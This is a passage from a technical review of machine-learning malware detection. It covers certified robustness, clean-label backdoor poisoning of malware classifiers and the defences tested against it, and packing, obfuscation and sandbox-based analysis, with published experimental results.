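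In the three-feature example, if the attacker may add or leave out the maps library, the ordinary model's score for the malware lies between −0.3 and 0.5. The lower end is below zero, so the file has no certificate. Verified training adjusts the weights to push the lower end above zero for as many malicious training files as possible, while keeping benign files on the benign side of the boundary.

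Calculating the exact range for a neural network usually takes too much computation, so the method calculates a wider range that is guaranteed to contain it. If the wider range stays above zero, no permitted change can make the file look benign. If it doesn't, an attack may or may not exist, because the lowest score in the range might belong to a combination of features that no permitted change produces.

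Unlike a monotone classifier, this approach can cover deletions. However, its guarantee holds only for the changes its designers specified, so it does not cover other alterations an attacker might make to the document.

### Certified sizes and the size of real changes

RS-Del's 128-byte certificate exceeds the median change made by two published attacks that alter only the headers of Windows programs. For the other attacks that Huang and colleagues examined, the median ran from tens of kilobytes to several megabytes. A change of 10 kilobytes is about 80 times the certified size, and a change of one megabyte is about 8,000 times that size. RS-Del reduced the success of some of these larger attacks in experiments, but the proof doesn't explain or guarantee that.

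Deleting more bytes can't close the gap. With equal voting thresholds, a unanimous vote certifies at most log(0.5)/log p bytes, where p is the fraction of bytes deleted. To certify 10,000 bytes, the detector would have to delete about 99.993% of the file, leaving about 70 bytes of a one-megabyte program in each copy. Huang and colleagues saw accuracy drop to 83.7% at a deletion rate of 99.9%, where the median certificate was 688 bytes. Unequal thresholds would certify several times more bytes, but the shortfall is far larger.

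Chunk voting can certify robustness to changes of many kilobytes if the changes are made in place and close together. Monotone detectors tolerate additions of any size. Neither guarantee covers an attacker who both inserts and hides content. The certified sizes shouldn't be ranked against each other because they measure different things.

| Method | Input | Changes covered | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
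| Monotone classifier | Features from Android apps or Windows programs | Additions | None on size |
| Random deletion | Bytes or instructions of Windows programs | Insertions, deletions and replacements | Median of 137 bytes at 99.5% deletion |
| Chunk voting | Bytes of a program | In-place changes | Fewer than (a − b)/2 chunks |
| Verified training | Features from the PDF tree | Specified insertions and deletions of subtrees | Set by the designers |

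All four methods concern static analysis. Random deletion can't be applied to a program before dynamic analysis, because a program with most of its bytes missing won't run. Huang and colleagues suggest applying it to the recorded sequence of system calls instead, but leave this for future work. The resulting certificate would hold only up to a certain number of altered entries in the record, but a small change to a program can alter many entries.

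Maps of the calls between an Android app's functions present a similar difficulty. Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) developed certificates for graph classifiers in general, covering added or deleted connections and changes to node attributes. To apply them to Android malware, a developer would first have to establish how many connections an attacker can change without breaking the app, which again means choosing Ω.

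## Experiments on poisoned training data

A certificate guarantees only that small changes to a file won't alter a model's verdict. An attacker who can influence the training data might still make the model learn a wrong rule.

Outsiders supply much of that data. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, explain that security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs, partly because harmless software is varied. Many of these programs come from platforms such as VirusTotal, where anyone can submit a file, and are already labelled by antivirus engines. There are too many for specialists to check by hand. A company could use only benign software of known origin, but Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, expect most developers to need the extra data and accept the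 risk.

An attacker can submit files to such a platform but can't choose their labels. Most recent experiments therefore use clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs and submits them. The antivirus engines correctly label these files benign, and a model trained on them learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software. The attacker can later hide malware by adding the same trigger. Because every label is correct, rechecking the labels doesn't expose the attack.

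### Four backdoor experiments

Severi and colleagues chose their triggers using a technique that explains which features drive a model's decisions. C. Li and colleagues (2022, not the reviewers Li and colleagues) used an automated search to find small triggers for attacking Android detectors. According to Tian and colleagues, this attack needs false labels, so it assumes a more powerful attacker.

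*Jigsaw Puzzle* (JP; Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's malware. Its trigger is meant to work only in combination with traits that one malware family shares. SBV, the attack of Tian and colleagues, relies on feature values that few training files have. Little other data contradicts the poisoned files, so a handful of them can determine what the model learns about those values.

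The table gives results under conditions that favour the attacker. The effect is the share of malware that a clean model detected but the poisoned model missed once the malware carried the trigger. EMBER is an older dataset related to *EMBER2024*, with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training. The figures for Severi and colleagues and for SBV come from their Windows tests.

| Attack | File types tested | Attacker's knowledge | Data poisoned | Malware missed | Division of the data |
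|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues | Windows, PDF, Android | Perfect, then limited | 1% of training files | Over 97% | EMBER's own training and test sets |
| C. Li and colleagues | Android | Perfect | 0.3% | 99% | Random, according to He and colleagues |
| JP | Android | Perfect, then limited | 0.1% of training files | 74–98% of the chosen family | Random, 67% for training |
| SBV | Windows, Android, PDF | Perfect, then limited | 0.01% of benign files | Over 99% | EMBER's own training and test sets |

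The poisoned models performed almost normally on files without the trigger. In the JP experiment, for example, the F1 score on these files stayed between 0.923 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for the clean model. A developer who ran only ordinary accuracy tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

Most of these results were weaker when the attacker faced realistic limits. When Severi and colleagues used only the 17 features that they could change in real Windows programs, a poisoned LightGBM model still recognised 56% to 83% of the malware with the trigger. When the attacker also had no access to the target model and only a fifth of the training data, poisoning 1% of the data lowered recognition by about 11 percentage points, and poisoning 4% lowered it by about 40. SBV was also fairly ineffective against LightGBM when the attacker had prepared it on a neural network. In all of these tests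 the attacker knew which features the detector used, an assumption that Tian and colleagues admit may be unrealistic.

JP held up better. When Yang and colleagues restricted the trigger to code they could insert into working apps, it still hid 79% to 93% of the malware in three families. In a reimplementation by He and colleagues, tested on seven families from the same collection of apps, triggers restricted in the same way succeeded in 56% to 100% of cases. The attack was less selective than intended, since the original triggers also hid 9% to 66% of other authors' malware.

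Part of the effect in such experiments may come from the trigger itself rather than from poisoning. As a control, Tian and colleagues added triggers to malware and tested it on a model trained on clean data. A 16-feature trigger designed by Severi and colleagues reduced the recognition of Windows malware to 19% without any poisoned files. It worked as an ordinary evasion attack, and adding 30 poisoned files raised recognition slightly. The SBV triggers for Windows had no effect on the clean model, so their success came from the poisoned files.

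### Searching the training data for poison

Activation clustering checks training data for poisoning using the values in a neural network's last hidden layer, which summarise the features the network has extracted from each file. In a poisoned file, these values should partly reflect the trigger. The method splits the files with each label into two groups by these values, and treats the label as poisoned if one group holds less than 35% of the files or if the groups are clearly separate.

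Yang and colleagues tried this method against JP. The malware split into groups of 4% and 96% in every model, so the method flagged it every time, although nobody had poisoned any malware. For one family, the benign files split 32% to 68% in the clean model and 44% to 56% in the poisoned one, so the size rule mislabelled both models.

The method assumes that unpoisoned files with the same label resemble one another. That may be reasonable for photographs of a single kind of object, but benign software ranges from games to printer drivers and forms separate groups even without an attack. The method also assumes that poisoned files have false labels, as when a picture of a dog is labelled "cat" but the network still represents it as a dog. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned file is a benign program correctly labelled benign.

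Severi and colleagues tested three filters that don't depend on a neural network. They ran the filters on the 32 features that mattered most to the model, assuming that an attacker would target these. Each poisoned dataset contained 6,000 files with a trigger among roughly 300,000 benign ones.

An isolation forest splits the data repeatedly at random values and counts how many splits it takes to separate each file from the rest. Unusual files take fewer splits. Two of the attacks by Severi and colleagues gave files rare combinations of features. In both, the isolation forest found all 6,000 poisoned files but also flagged 11,000 to 15,000 benign ones. Against their third attack, which copied combinations that already occurred in benign software, it found 204 poisoned files in the test with LightGBM and 175 in the test with a neural network.

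The other two filters did worse. Spectral signatures find the direction in which the benign files vary most and remove the 15% that lie farthest along it. This removed between 328 and 962 of the poisoned files, while deleting 15% of the files at random would have removed about 900. A clustering method that looks for dense groups removed up to 3,825 poisoned files, but it also removed between 93,000 and 138,000 benign files.

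The stealthy attack was also the weakest, which makes these results less discouraging than they look. Before any filtering, LightGBM recognised 83% of the malware with the stealthy trigger, compared with 56% and 59% for the two conspicuous ones. Attackers who want to escape the filter may therefore see most of their malware caught. The isolation forest, however, depended on the choice of 32 features, and found only about 1% of the poisoned files when it used all 2,351.

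### Checking scanned files and finished models

STRIP checks each file that reaches the deployed model by blending it with 100 random clean files and classifying each mixture. An ordinary file should produce varied verdicts, while a strong trigger should push nearly all the mixtures towards the same one. In an image, a trigger such as a coloured sticker remains visible after blending. But the feature lists used in malware detection are mostly zeros, and adding two together can produce a list unlike that of any app in the training data, which makes the model's verdicts uncertain even when the trigger is present.

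Yang and colleagues first tested STRIP on a conventional backdoor that hid any malware that carried the trigger. When set to raise false alarms on 15% of clean files, STRIP missed 34% of the files with the trigger. At the same setting, it missed 88% to 90% of files with a JP trigger. STRIP relies on the trigger still working when a file is mixed with any other, but a JP trigger also needs the traits of the right malware family.

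Neural Cleanse inspects the model itself. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that would move every file into that class, and an unusually small change suggests a backdoor. This works best with many classes, because the suspicious one stands out from the others, but a malware detector has only two. Yang and colleagues adapted the method and found that making malware look benign took 21 added features in the clean models and between 20 and 28 in the poisoned ones, so ordinary weaknesses in the clean models were as easy to find as the backdoor.

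MNTD also inspects the model, but it learns from examples what a backdoor looks like. In these tests, the defender went through the following steps:

1. Train 2,304 small clean models and 2,304 models with random backdoors.
2. Send the same set of artificial files to all of them and record the answers.
3. Train a second classifier to tell from the answers which models have a backdoor.
4. Send the files to the suspicious model and let this classifier judge its answers.

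Yang and colleagues measured the results by AUC, the chance that the method rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. MNTD scored 0.919 against the stealthiest attack of Severi and colleagues and 0.960 against the conventional Android backdoor. It scored at most 0.557 against JP triggers that could use any feature, and at most 0.566 against triggers made of code that the attacker could insert into working apps. Giving it the exact set of features that this second kind of trigger could use didn't help.

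The gap between 0.919 and 0.557 isn't all due to JP's selective trigger. The first test used Windows files with 4% of the training data poisoned, and the second used Android apps with 0.1% to 0.2% poisoned. A smaller share of poisoned data might be harder to detect whatever the trigger does. Even when MNTD succeeds, the developer learns only that the model is suspect, and still has to find the poisoned files or train a new model on other data.

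Yang and colleagues considered scanning for a separate backdoor in each malware family, but an attacker could divide a family into smaller groups and give each its own trigger. They thought removing features that distinguish families was more promising, because selective triggers worked less cleanly for families that resembled other malware.

### Changing the labels, the training or the features

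KuafuDet relabels malware that the detector has passed as benign. This could help when an attacker gets malware into the training data under a benign label, but there is nothing to relabel in a clean-label attack, because the poisoned files really are benign.

Confusion training, the method of Qi et al., relies on models learning triggers easily. The defender trains a model on the suspicious dataset together with a small set of trusted files that carry random labels. The random labels contradict what the model learns from normal files, so it stops classifying those correctly. The trusted files contain no trigger, so the model still learns the link between the trigger and its label. Files that the model still classifies according to their given labels are therefore probably poisoned. He et al. report that this worked against the Windows attack of Severi et al. This is encouraging, though JP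 and SBV are harder tests.

Tian and colleagues tested eight existing defences against SBV (He and colleagues put the total at ten) and found that five failed, while the other three either harmed the model or worked only on some datasets. They then tried to remove the weakness behind the attack by compressing the features so that the sparsely populated regions disappeared. They report that this made the models much more robust and that some of the failed defences began to work. Compression changes how the detector represents files, so it would count as a stage 2 defence even though it counters a stage 1 attack.

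### Poisoning a detector that keeps retraining

An attacker has repeated chances to poison the training data of a detector that regularly takes in new files. In May 2026, three researchers in Prague simulated one such update in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*. They divided a balanced set of Windows programs into four parts: 40% to train the original detector, 20% as the incoming feed, 20% to train a filter and 20% for the final test. The simulated attacker altered working malware until a substitute model classified some of it as benign, then added it to the feed.

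The attack had no trigger and aimed to make the detector worse at recognising malware in general. When the altered files entered the training data labelled as benign, the detector's recall fell from 94.7% to 86.0% in the worst case, with less than 3% of the data poisoned. The least altered files did the most damage. Recall stayed at about 93% with more heavily altered files, even though they made up 5% to 7% of the data. The altered files did no noticeable harm when they were labelled correctly.

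The drop in recall overstates the damage to the model. The false positive rate also fell, from 3.2% to 0.9%, and the AUC for telling malware from benign files stayed at 0.992. The retrained detector had a higher threshold, 0.79 instead of 0.60, so a file needed a higher score to be flagged. Lowering the threshold would probably restore much of the lost recall. Comparing both detectors at the same false positive rate would show how much.

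The researchers also tested a filter that examines files before they enter the training data. It uses three models, based on the distribution of byte values, on text and library names, and on the file's structure, and admits a file only if all three agree on it. The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered malware, and the structural model alone stopped 94.2%. It also kept out 15.5% of the clean files, which could be a serious loss if these include the unusual programs that a detector most needs to learn about. The lightly altered files were more harmful, and the researchers describe them as highly detectable too, but give no comparable rate.

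The claim that stage 1 has no defence no longer holds, since the Prague filter cleans the dataset before training begins. The claim was already doubtful in 2020, when Severi and colleagues used an isolation forest to delete poisoned files from a dataset. A narrower gap remains because the filter looks for malware posing as benign software, and the files submitted in a clean-label attack are benign. All three models might agree on such a file and let it in, but the experiment didn't include one.

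### Whether a backdoor makes evasion easier

Most researchers study poisoning and evasion separately, which Tian, Kong and colleagues criticise. Earlier work on image recognition found that the two attacks reinforce each other. A study by He and colleagues tested whether this also happens with malware, using the 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016 on which Yang and colleagues had developed JP.

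They poisoned models to help seven malware families evade detection. For each family they built three kinds of trigger: one that could use any feature, one limited to features an attacker can change in a real app, and one limited to features an attacker can't change. They then took 100 malicious apps that both the poisoned and the clean model detected, and attacked both models with an evasion method that could query its target ten times. The evasion method did not deliberately use the trigger.

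The table shows how much more often evasion succeeded against the poisoned model, in percentage points. A negative number means the poisoned model was harder to evade.

| Family | Any feature | Changeable features | Unchangeable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | +10 | +12 | −6 |
| Tencentprotect | +11 | +7 | +21* |
| Anydown | +10 | +4 | −7 |
| Leadbolt | +12 | +16* | +8 |
| Eldorado | −1 | −14* | 0 |
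| Jiagu | +4 | −3 | +8 |
| Kuguo | −18* | 0 | −11 |

With 100 apps in each test, differences of this size can easily arise by chance. He and colleagues report no significance tests, but the published rates are enough for a simple one. If the true rate is about 30% for both models, the measured rates will differ by more than 13 points in roughly one comparison out of 20. The asterisks mark the four differences that pass the corresponding test at the 5% level. About one of the 21 comparisons should pass by chance. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only +21 and −18 remain significant, the second narrowly, and they have opposite signs.

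He and colleagues found that evasion succeeded in 32.7% of attempts against the poisoned models and 29.7% against the clean ones. They conclude that poisoned models are not necessarily easier to evade. The data support this conclusion but don't show that poisoning has no effect, because the small average increase could be real or accidental. If both models faced the same 100 apps, as the description suggests, comparing the results app by app could be a more sensitive test. Training each model several times would also show how much the rates vary when the poison stays the same.

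A second suggestion has weaker support. He and colleagues noticed that three families became harder to evade when the trigger used only unchangeable features, and they propose that defenders might plant such triggers to protect a model. The three differences, −6, −7 and −11 points, could all be due to chance. The only clear result for these triggers is an increase of 21 points for Tencentprotect, which would make such a defence harmful.

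### Time, overall accuracy and data cleaning

He and colleagues' objection to randomly divided data applies to JP. Yang and colleagues deliberately divided their apps at random to study the backdoor without the effects of changing software. Three of them had helped write the original *TESSERACT* paper, which argues for time-ordered tests, so they knew what a random division leaves out. He and colleagues also used a random division in their own experiment. The objection applies to the EMBER results only if EMBER's ready-made training and test sets mix files from different dates.

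A backdoor could weaken over time if newer benign software came to share the trigger's features, or if the attacker's own malware changed until it no longer had the traits that JP depends on. It could also last, because a detector that retrains on all its old data would keep the poisoned files for years. Researchers would learn more by following a single backdoor through several rounds of retraining than by testing another attack with a lower share of poison. The Prague study covered only one round, with 12,500 files.

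Few studies examine poisoning that lowers general accuracy. They include the 2014 attack on malware clustering and the Prague study, which concerns detection itself and cites a 2023 analysis of flipped labels in malware detectors by Aryal and colleagues. Neither the 2014 attack nor the Prague study shows an attacker raising the number of false alarms, and false alarms became rarer in the Prague experiment.

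The experiments also skip most of the checks that a poisoned file would have to pass in practice. Severi and colleagues came closest to testing them. They added triggers to 100 benign and 100 malicious Windows programs for each of two models and ran the results in a sandbox. The benign programs they managed to alter all kept their benign labels, and neither of two commercial antivirus engines flagged them. Between 61% and 66% of the altered malware still worked. This suggests that clean-label files could get through the labelling process, at least on the day they arrive.

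The Prague researchers gave their altered malware benign labels and measured the damage. They assumed this mislabelling, the step that matters most to their attack, so their result shows what happens if labelling fails but not how often it would. A delay before labelling, like the one Joyce and colleagues used, can correct some of these mistakes. Nobody in these experiments submitted altered malware to several antivirus products, waited a month or more, and counted how many files still had a benign label.

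## Experiments on hidden and disguised program features

A correctly labelled file can still mislead a detector if its features reveal little about what the program does. He and colleagues give the example of a malicious music player that secretly reads the user's location. Obfuscation hides the code that does this. Variant generation leaves the code visible but rearranges the app's features until it resembles a map app, which would normally read the location. To generate variants, an attacker must know which features of a malware family look malicious, so the method is hard to extend to new families. Obfuscation rarely targets a particular detector and usually requires no knowledge of one.

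### The limits of static analysis

By 2007, researchers had built detectors that searched for malicious behaviour instead of fixed byte patterns. One looked for programs that find their own file and copy it elsewhere, however their code was written. It had to work out which system functions a program calls and whether the same file name reaches both the call that finds the file and the call that copies it. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) asked how easily an attacker could stop the detector from working this out.

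The experiments used opaque constants, pieces of code that always produce the same number but make that number hard to work out from reading the code alone. Programs use fixed numbers to specify where to jump next and where to find data. Replacing these numbers with opaque constants can prevent a static analyser from tracing the order of execution, the system calls and the flow of data.

In the strongest version, the number depends on a logical formula such as

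(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) and …,

where each letter is either true or false. The 3SAT problem asks whether any choice of values makes every bracket true. 3SAT is NP-hard, and computer scientists know of no method that solves every large formula quickly. An analyser that could always determine the exact value of these constants would also solve 3SAT, so better engineering alone is unlikely to remove this limit.

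The proof concerns the worst case, so a particular formula may still be easy to solve. A detector also may not need the exact value of every constant. Heavy obfuscation can itself look suspicious, but Moser and colleagues warn that flagging it would raise false alarms on legitimate software that uses it.

The experiment was small. A research detector that had recognised three worms missed all of them after obfuscation, as did two of four commercial virus scanners. The research detector relied on a disassembler, a program that turns machine code into readable instructions, and the disassembler could not follow the obfuscated code. This result mainly shows a weakness in the tools of the time, so the general claim rests on the proof. Obfuscation also increased the code size of Linux programs by 237% on average and made computation-heavy programs run about 50% slower.

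### What classifiers learn from packed programs

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a short routine that restores the code when the program runs. Static analysis should then find little useful information, yet many machine-learning detectors had done well on packed files. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) investigated why.

They collected 50,724 Windows programs from 2017: 33,681 packed malicious programs, 12,647 packed benign ones and 4,396 unpacked benign ones. They then packed these programs again with nine widely used packers, so that they knew which packer had produced each file. Their main classifier, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), used 56,543 static features.

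| Training files | Test files | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacked benign, packed malware | Packed benign | 23.4% false alarms, compared with 2.6% on unpacked benign files |
| Benign files from four packers, malware from the other five | The same packers with the roles reversed | 0.01% to 12.6% correct |
| Benign files and malware from eight packers | Files from the ninth packer | 5% to 83% false alarms, 2% to 5% of malware missed |
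| Benign files and malware from all nine packers | Packed files found in circulation | 7% false alarms, 42% of malware missed |

When only the malware was packed, the classifier partly learned to detect packing. When benign and malicious files were packed with different packers, it learned to recognise the packers and misclassified almost every file when the packers were swapped. A separate test confirmed that packers are easy to recognise, as a classifier trained to identify the packer had a precision and recall of 99.99%.

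The classifier did better than expected when benign files and malware were packed with the same packers, because packers leave parts of a file intact. In several tests it relied on the headers of cabinet archives, a format that many Windows installers use. These headers appeared in about 39% of the benign programs but only 4% of the malicious ones, so they helped the classifier guess correctly even though they don't show whether a program does anything malicious. The version information stored in a file was also useful. One packer, kkrunchy, removes it, and the false alarm rate reached 83% when kkrunchy was left out of the training data.

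Aghakhani and colleagues also wrote a packer that encrypts the whole program. The classifier still reached 72.7% accuracy on these files, mostly because the benign programs were larger. When the researchers removed file size and entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the bytes are) and repeated the feature selection, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

Aghakhani and colleagues divided their files at random, so their results may be optimistic for newer malware, but the results still cast doubt on earlier scores. Of the 30 papers on static detection they reviewed, ten didn't mention packing or obfuscation and ten covered only unpacked programs. Seven claimed to work on packed files without examining whether their data were biased, and the other three used unreliable packing detection and few packers. Packing can also corrupt the labels collected at stage 1. Of 613 harmless Windows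 programs packed with one commercial product, 564 were each flagged by more than ten VirusTotal scanners, so a labelling rule based on votes could count them as malware.

### Packing that looks like ordinary code

Analysts often use entropy to decide whether a file is packed. It is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of bytes with value i. A file that repeats one byte has an entropy of 0, and a file in which all 256 values are equally common has an entropy of 8. Compressed and encrypted data usually come close to 8, while ordinary machine code averages about 6.2. Many tools treat anything above 7 as packed.

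Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem*, tested the assumption that files with entropy below 7 are unpacked. They chose 50,000 malicious Windows programs from 2013 to 2019 with entropy below 7 in every section and in the whole file. They ran each program for up to 40 minutes and checked whether it executed code it had just written into memory. Of the 46,295 programs that showed enough activity, 31.5% used low-entropy packing. Another 11.6% hid high-entropy code in gaps between the parts of the file that entropy checks examine. Low-entropy packing is possible because swapping each byte value consistently for another disguises the code without changing the byte frequencies, and therefore the entropy.

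Mantovani and colleagues then combined the static features of 15 earlier studies and trained three kinds of classifier to separate the 14,583 packed programs from 26,326 unpacked ones. A random forest wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the unpacked programs but missed 27% to 33% of the packed ones, depending on the features and the size of the training set. A neural network missed 12% to 16% and wrongly flagged 6% to 7%. They conclude that even the best classifier found only 70% of the packed programs, which fits the random forest but understates the neural network's 84% to 88%.

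The classifiers in this experiment learned, with limited success, to recognise packing rather than malware, so their errors don't show how much malware would escape a detector. Every program was malicious, and at least 21 antivirus engines had already flagged each one. The results matter most to dataset builders, because a researcher who uses low entropy to select "unpacked" malware could end up with a set in which nearly a third of the files are packed.

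### Watching the program run

Packed code has to unpack itself before it can run, and most obfuscation no longer matters once the instructions execute. Moser and colleagues therefore recommended adding dynamic analysis to static analysis.

A program may do very little in a sandbox, though. Mantovani and colleagues discarded 3,705 of their 50,000 files, about 7%, because they showed too little activity. These programs may have crashed, lacked a component they needed, or detected the virtual machine they were running on. Others may act only when the user opens a particular bank's website. Testing every path through a program to trigger such behaviour is rarely feasible, since 20 independent yes-or-no branches already give 2²⁰ paths, more than a million.

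Miramirkhani and colleagues (2017), as described by He and colleagues, found that missing signs of wear and tear can reveal a sandbox, because a fresh virtual machine lacks the traces that a computer accumulates in daily use. Kondracki and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to tell real Android devices from well-known mobile sandboxes, with 98.54% accuracy.

Taint tracking, a more detailed form of monitoring, labels sensitive data, such as a phone's identifier, and follows the labels through the program. Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar (2008), in *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment*, argue that the technique works well for detecting attacks on benign software but faces several difficulties when the program itself may be malicious. A malware author, unlike the author of a benign program, has a reason to write code that strips the labels from the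 data.

### From the sandbox to real machines

*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) compares models trained on sandbox records with models trained on records from endpoints, the computers people use. Adjusted versions of the models used methods meant to make them rely on signs of malware that hold across conditions.

| Training records | Test records | Model | Approximate performance |
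|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | Standard, from earlier studies | 95% |
| Sandbox | Endpoint | Standard | 17% |
| Sandbox | Endpoint | Adjusted | 22% |
| Endpoint | Endpoint | Standard | 49% |
| Endpoint | Endpoint | Adjusted | 52% |

The fall from 95% to 17% is a rough comparison because the 95% figure comes from other studies. The difference between 17% and 49% is better evidence of how much performance improves when the training and test records come from the same kind of environment. One reason for the improvement is that a model trained on sandbox records can mistake sandbox-evasion tricks for typical malware behaviour. Even the models trained on endpoint records performed far below the published sandbox results, so collecting records from real machines would solve only part of the problem.

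Another approach is to examine a computer's memory, where a packed program may already have restored its code. Nti (2026), in *EGAMA-RC*, used features from memory snapshots, including running processes, loaded modules and signs that one program had inserted code into another. The system accepts a prediction automatically if the estimated risk is low and sends the other cases for review or further analysis. It accepted predictions for 93.12% of test samples, and 99.86% of these were correct.

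At that rate, a company that checked 10,000 samples would have nearly 700 left for review or further analysis. The pooled results also include BODMAS, a static dataset of 134,435 files, so they don't measure the memory features alone. In the ordinary test on the main memory dataset, Nti split the samples at random, but a separate test withheld whole malware families from training. The model took about 0.005 milliseconds per sample, but this seems to exclude capturing the memory and extracting the features. These figures don't show whether the accuracy would hold on endpoints, where sandbox-trained models did so badly.

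### Recovering hidden code

Some defenders run a program in order to undo its disguise. *LOOP*, a method from 2015, targets opaque predicates, which are conditions that look uncertain but always have the same outcome. It works in three main steps:

1. Run the program and record the instructions it executes.
2. Turn the conditions along this path into logical formulas.
3. Use a constraint solver to check whether a condition could ever have had the other outcome. If not, the branch is fake and the analyst can ignore it.

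This partly answers the argument from 3SAT. The recording contains the values that the opaque constants produced, so the solver doesn't have to work them out from the code. Solvers also handle many individual formulas quickly, even though no known method is fast for all of them. However, a recording covers only the path the program took.

Malton (2017) monitors Android apps as they run on a phone. It tracks sensitive data between an app's Java code and its native code, which runs directly on the processor. It is also designed to trigger behaviour that a single run would miss. To do this, it runs the app with real inputs, records the condition at each branch and calculates an input that would make the app take the other branch. Malton depends on Valgrind, a framework for instrumenting programs, and He and colleagues point out that malware can evade Malton with checks designed to detect emulators.

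More recent unpackers use features built into the processor, which are harder for a program to detect. API-Xray (2021) rebuilds the import table, the list of system functions that a Windows program uses, by following the program's jumps to find the functions it calls. Packers often destroy or hide this table, which leaves an unpacked program unable to run and hard to analyse. Happer (2021) watches a packed Android app run, identifies what its packer is doing and chooses a suitable way to collect the hidden code from memory. Its developers found 27 distinct packing behaviours in their tests. LoopHPCs (2023) uses hardware performance counters, which record events inside the processor. It unpacked programs more successfully than the software tools its developers compared it with, although some researchers had doubted that the counters were consistent enough for security work.

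| Tool | What it recovers | What it needs | Reported tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malton | Behaviour and data flows of Android apps | Valgrind on a phone | Android malware |
| API-Xray | Import tables of Windows programs | Intel's Branch Trace Store and support for non-executable memory | Complex commercial packers |
| Happer | Hidden code of Android apps | ARM tracing and hardware breakpoints | 12 commercial packers, over 24,000 apps |
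| LoopHPCs | Code of packed programs | Intel's event sampling and branch records | Comparison with software unpackers |

Even on desktop computers the choice of tools is limited, because LoopHPCs needs tracing that AMD processors lack. An antivirus company can buy suitable machines for its laboratory but can't choose the processors in its customers' computers.

Some packers also violate the assumptions behind general unpacking tools. Aghakhani and colleagues explain that these tools often rely on the whole original program being in memory at some moment. The most complex packers restore only a fragment at a time, sometimes a single instruction. Others translate the program into an invented instruction set and never restore the original code. Mantovani and colleagues left this last group out of their study, so their 31.5% figure excludes it.

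### Features meant to survive disguise

A detector can use features that a disguise barely affects instead of trying to undo the disguise. APIGraph (2020) groups Android system calls with similar meanings, using relationships described in the official Android documentation. If malware replaces one call for reading the phone's identifier with another, the two calls can fall into the same group, so the feature stays the same. APIGraph's main purpose was to keep detectors accurate as Android changes. It may also help against simple substitutions, but it can't group calls that the extractor never finds.

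FARM (2020) starts with static features, dynamic features and calls to groups of system functions, then transforms them in ways that are hard to reverse. An attacker who knows which transformed values would look benign can't easily work out which changes to the app would produce them. However, the attacker can still change an app, submit it and see whether the verdict changes.

CorDroid (2023) combines two descriptions of an Android app because a disguise that alters one may leave the other largely intact. The first is a map of calls involving sensitive functions. The second records how often each type of instruction follows another:

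Pᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼ / Σₖ nᵢₖ,

where nᵢⱼ is the number of times instruction type j comes directly after type i. Renaming every function in the app doesn't change these frequencies. Inserting useless instructions does, but it needn't alter the calls to sensitive functions. According to He and colleagues, CorDroid detected obfuscated apps effectively.

MaskDroid (2024) hides parts of an app's call graph, the map of which functions call which, during training. The model has to reconstruct the whole graph from what remains, so that it learns not to depend on a few functions. It also learns to give apps with the same label similar representations, which separates malware more clearly from benign software. As noted earlier, these changes modestly reduced attack success in tests on AndroZoo apps, from 41.5% to 32%.

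### Whether call graphs are robust

Researchers have built several detectors on call graphs because the relationships between functions should survive a disguise that changes the surface of the code. A malware author can rename functions, encrypt text or reorder the code, but malware that sends text messages still has to reach the system function that sends them.

A call graph depends on the extractor finding the calls. Moser and colleagues hid calls in Windows and Linux programs, and packing can hide almost the entire graph until the program runs. Android apps can also use reflection to select a function by name while running, so a static extractor may miss the connection.

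Attackers then found ways to alter the graph without hiding anything. The malicious calls may have to stay, but the attacker can add other functions and connections until the graph resembles that of a benign app. HRAT (2021) and BagAmmo (2023) target call-graph detectors this way, and He and colleagues classify both as needing only limited knowledge of the detector. Because of such attacks, the review no longer considers call-graph features robust and calls for representations that don't use them.

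That conclusion is right for attackers who target the detector but probably too broad for ordinary obfuscation. Most obfuscation in circulation doesn't target a particular feature extractor, and the HRAT and BagAmmo results don't show that CorDroid fails on the obfuscated apps it was built to detect. Call graphs could still help a company detect common malware, as long as it doesn't rely on them against attackers who have studied its detector.

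Other researchers have tried to repair call-graph detectors. MaskDroid's training gives only partial protection. According to Nti, IADGuard tries to correct the manipulated structure of an Android app and addresses attacks on working apps as well as on lists of features. A fair test of either method would use attackers who know about the defence and change their additions to get around it.

### How many defences use only static features

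The table sorts 18 defences by the information their developers tested them on. They include Transcendent, which rejects verdicts on files that differ too much from the training data; MalProtect, which looks for signs of an attack in sequences of queries; and AutoRobust, which trains a model on altered records of program behaviour. MaskDroid appears at stage 3 because its protection comes from how the model is trained.

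| Stage | Static features only | Information from running programs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dataset | Isolation forest, the Prague filter | | |
| 2. Features | APIGraph, CorDroid | Malton, API-Xray, Happer, LoopHPCs | FARM |
| 3. Model | Drebin with evenly spread weights, verified training for PDF files, RS-Del, MalSets, MaskDroid | AutoRobust | |
| 4. Deployment | Transcendent, MalProtect | | Nti's triage system |

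Eleven of the 18 defences used only static features, including nine of the 11 outside stage 2. The claim that developers tested their defences only on static features is therefore largely true of methods that clean a dataset or protect a model, but false for stage 2, where unpackers have to run the program. However, API-Xray, Happer and LoopHPCs recover code for later analysis, and success at that task doesn't show that a model trained on behaviour can withstand an attack.

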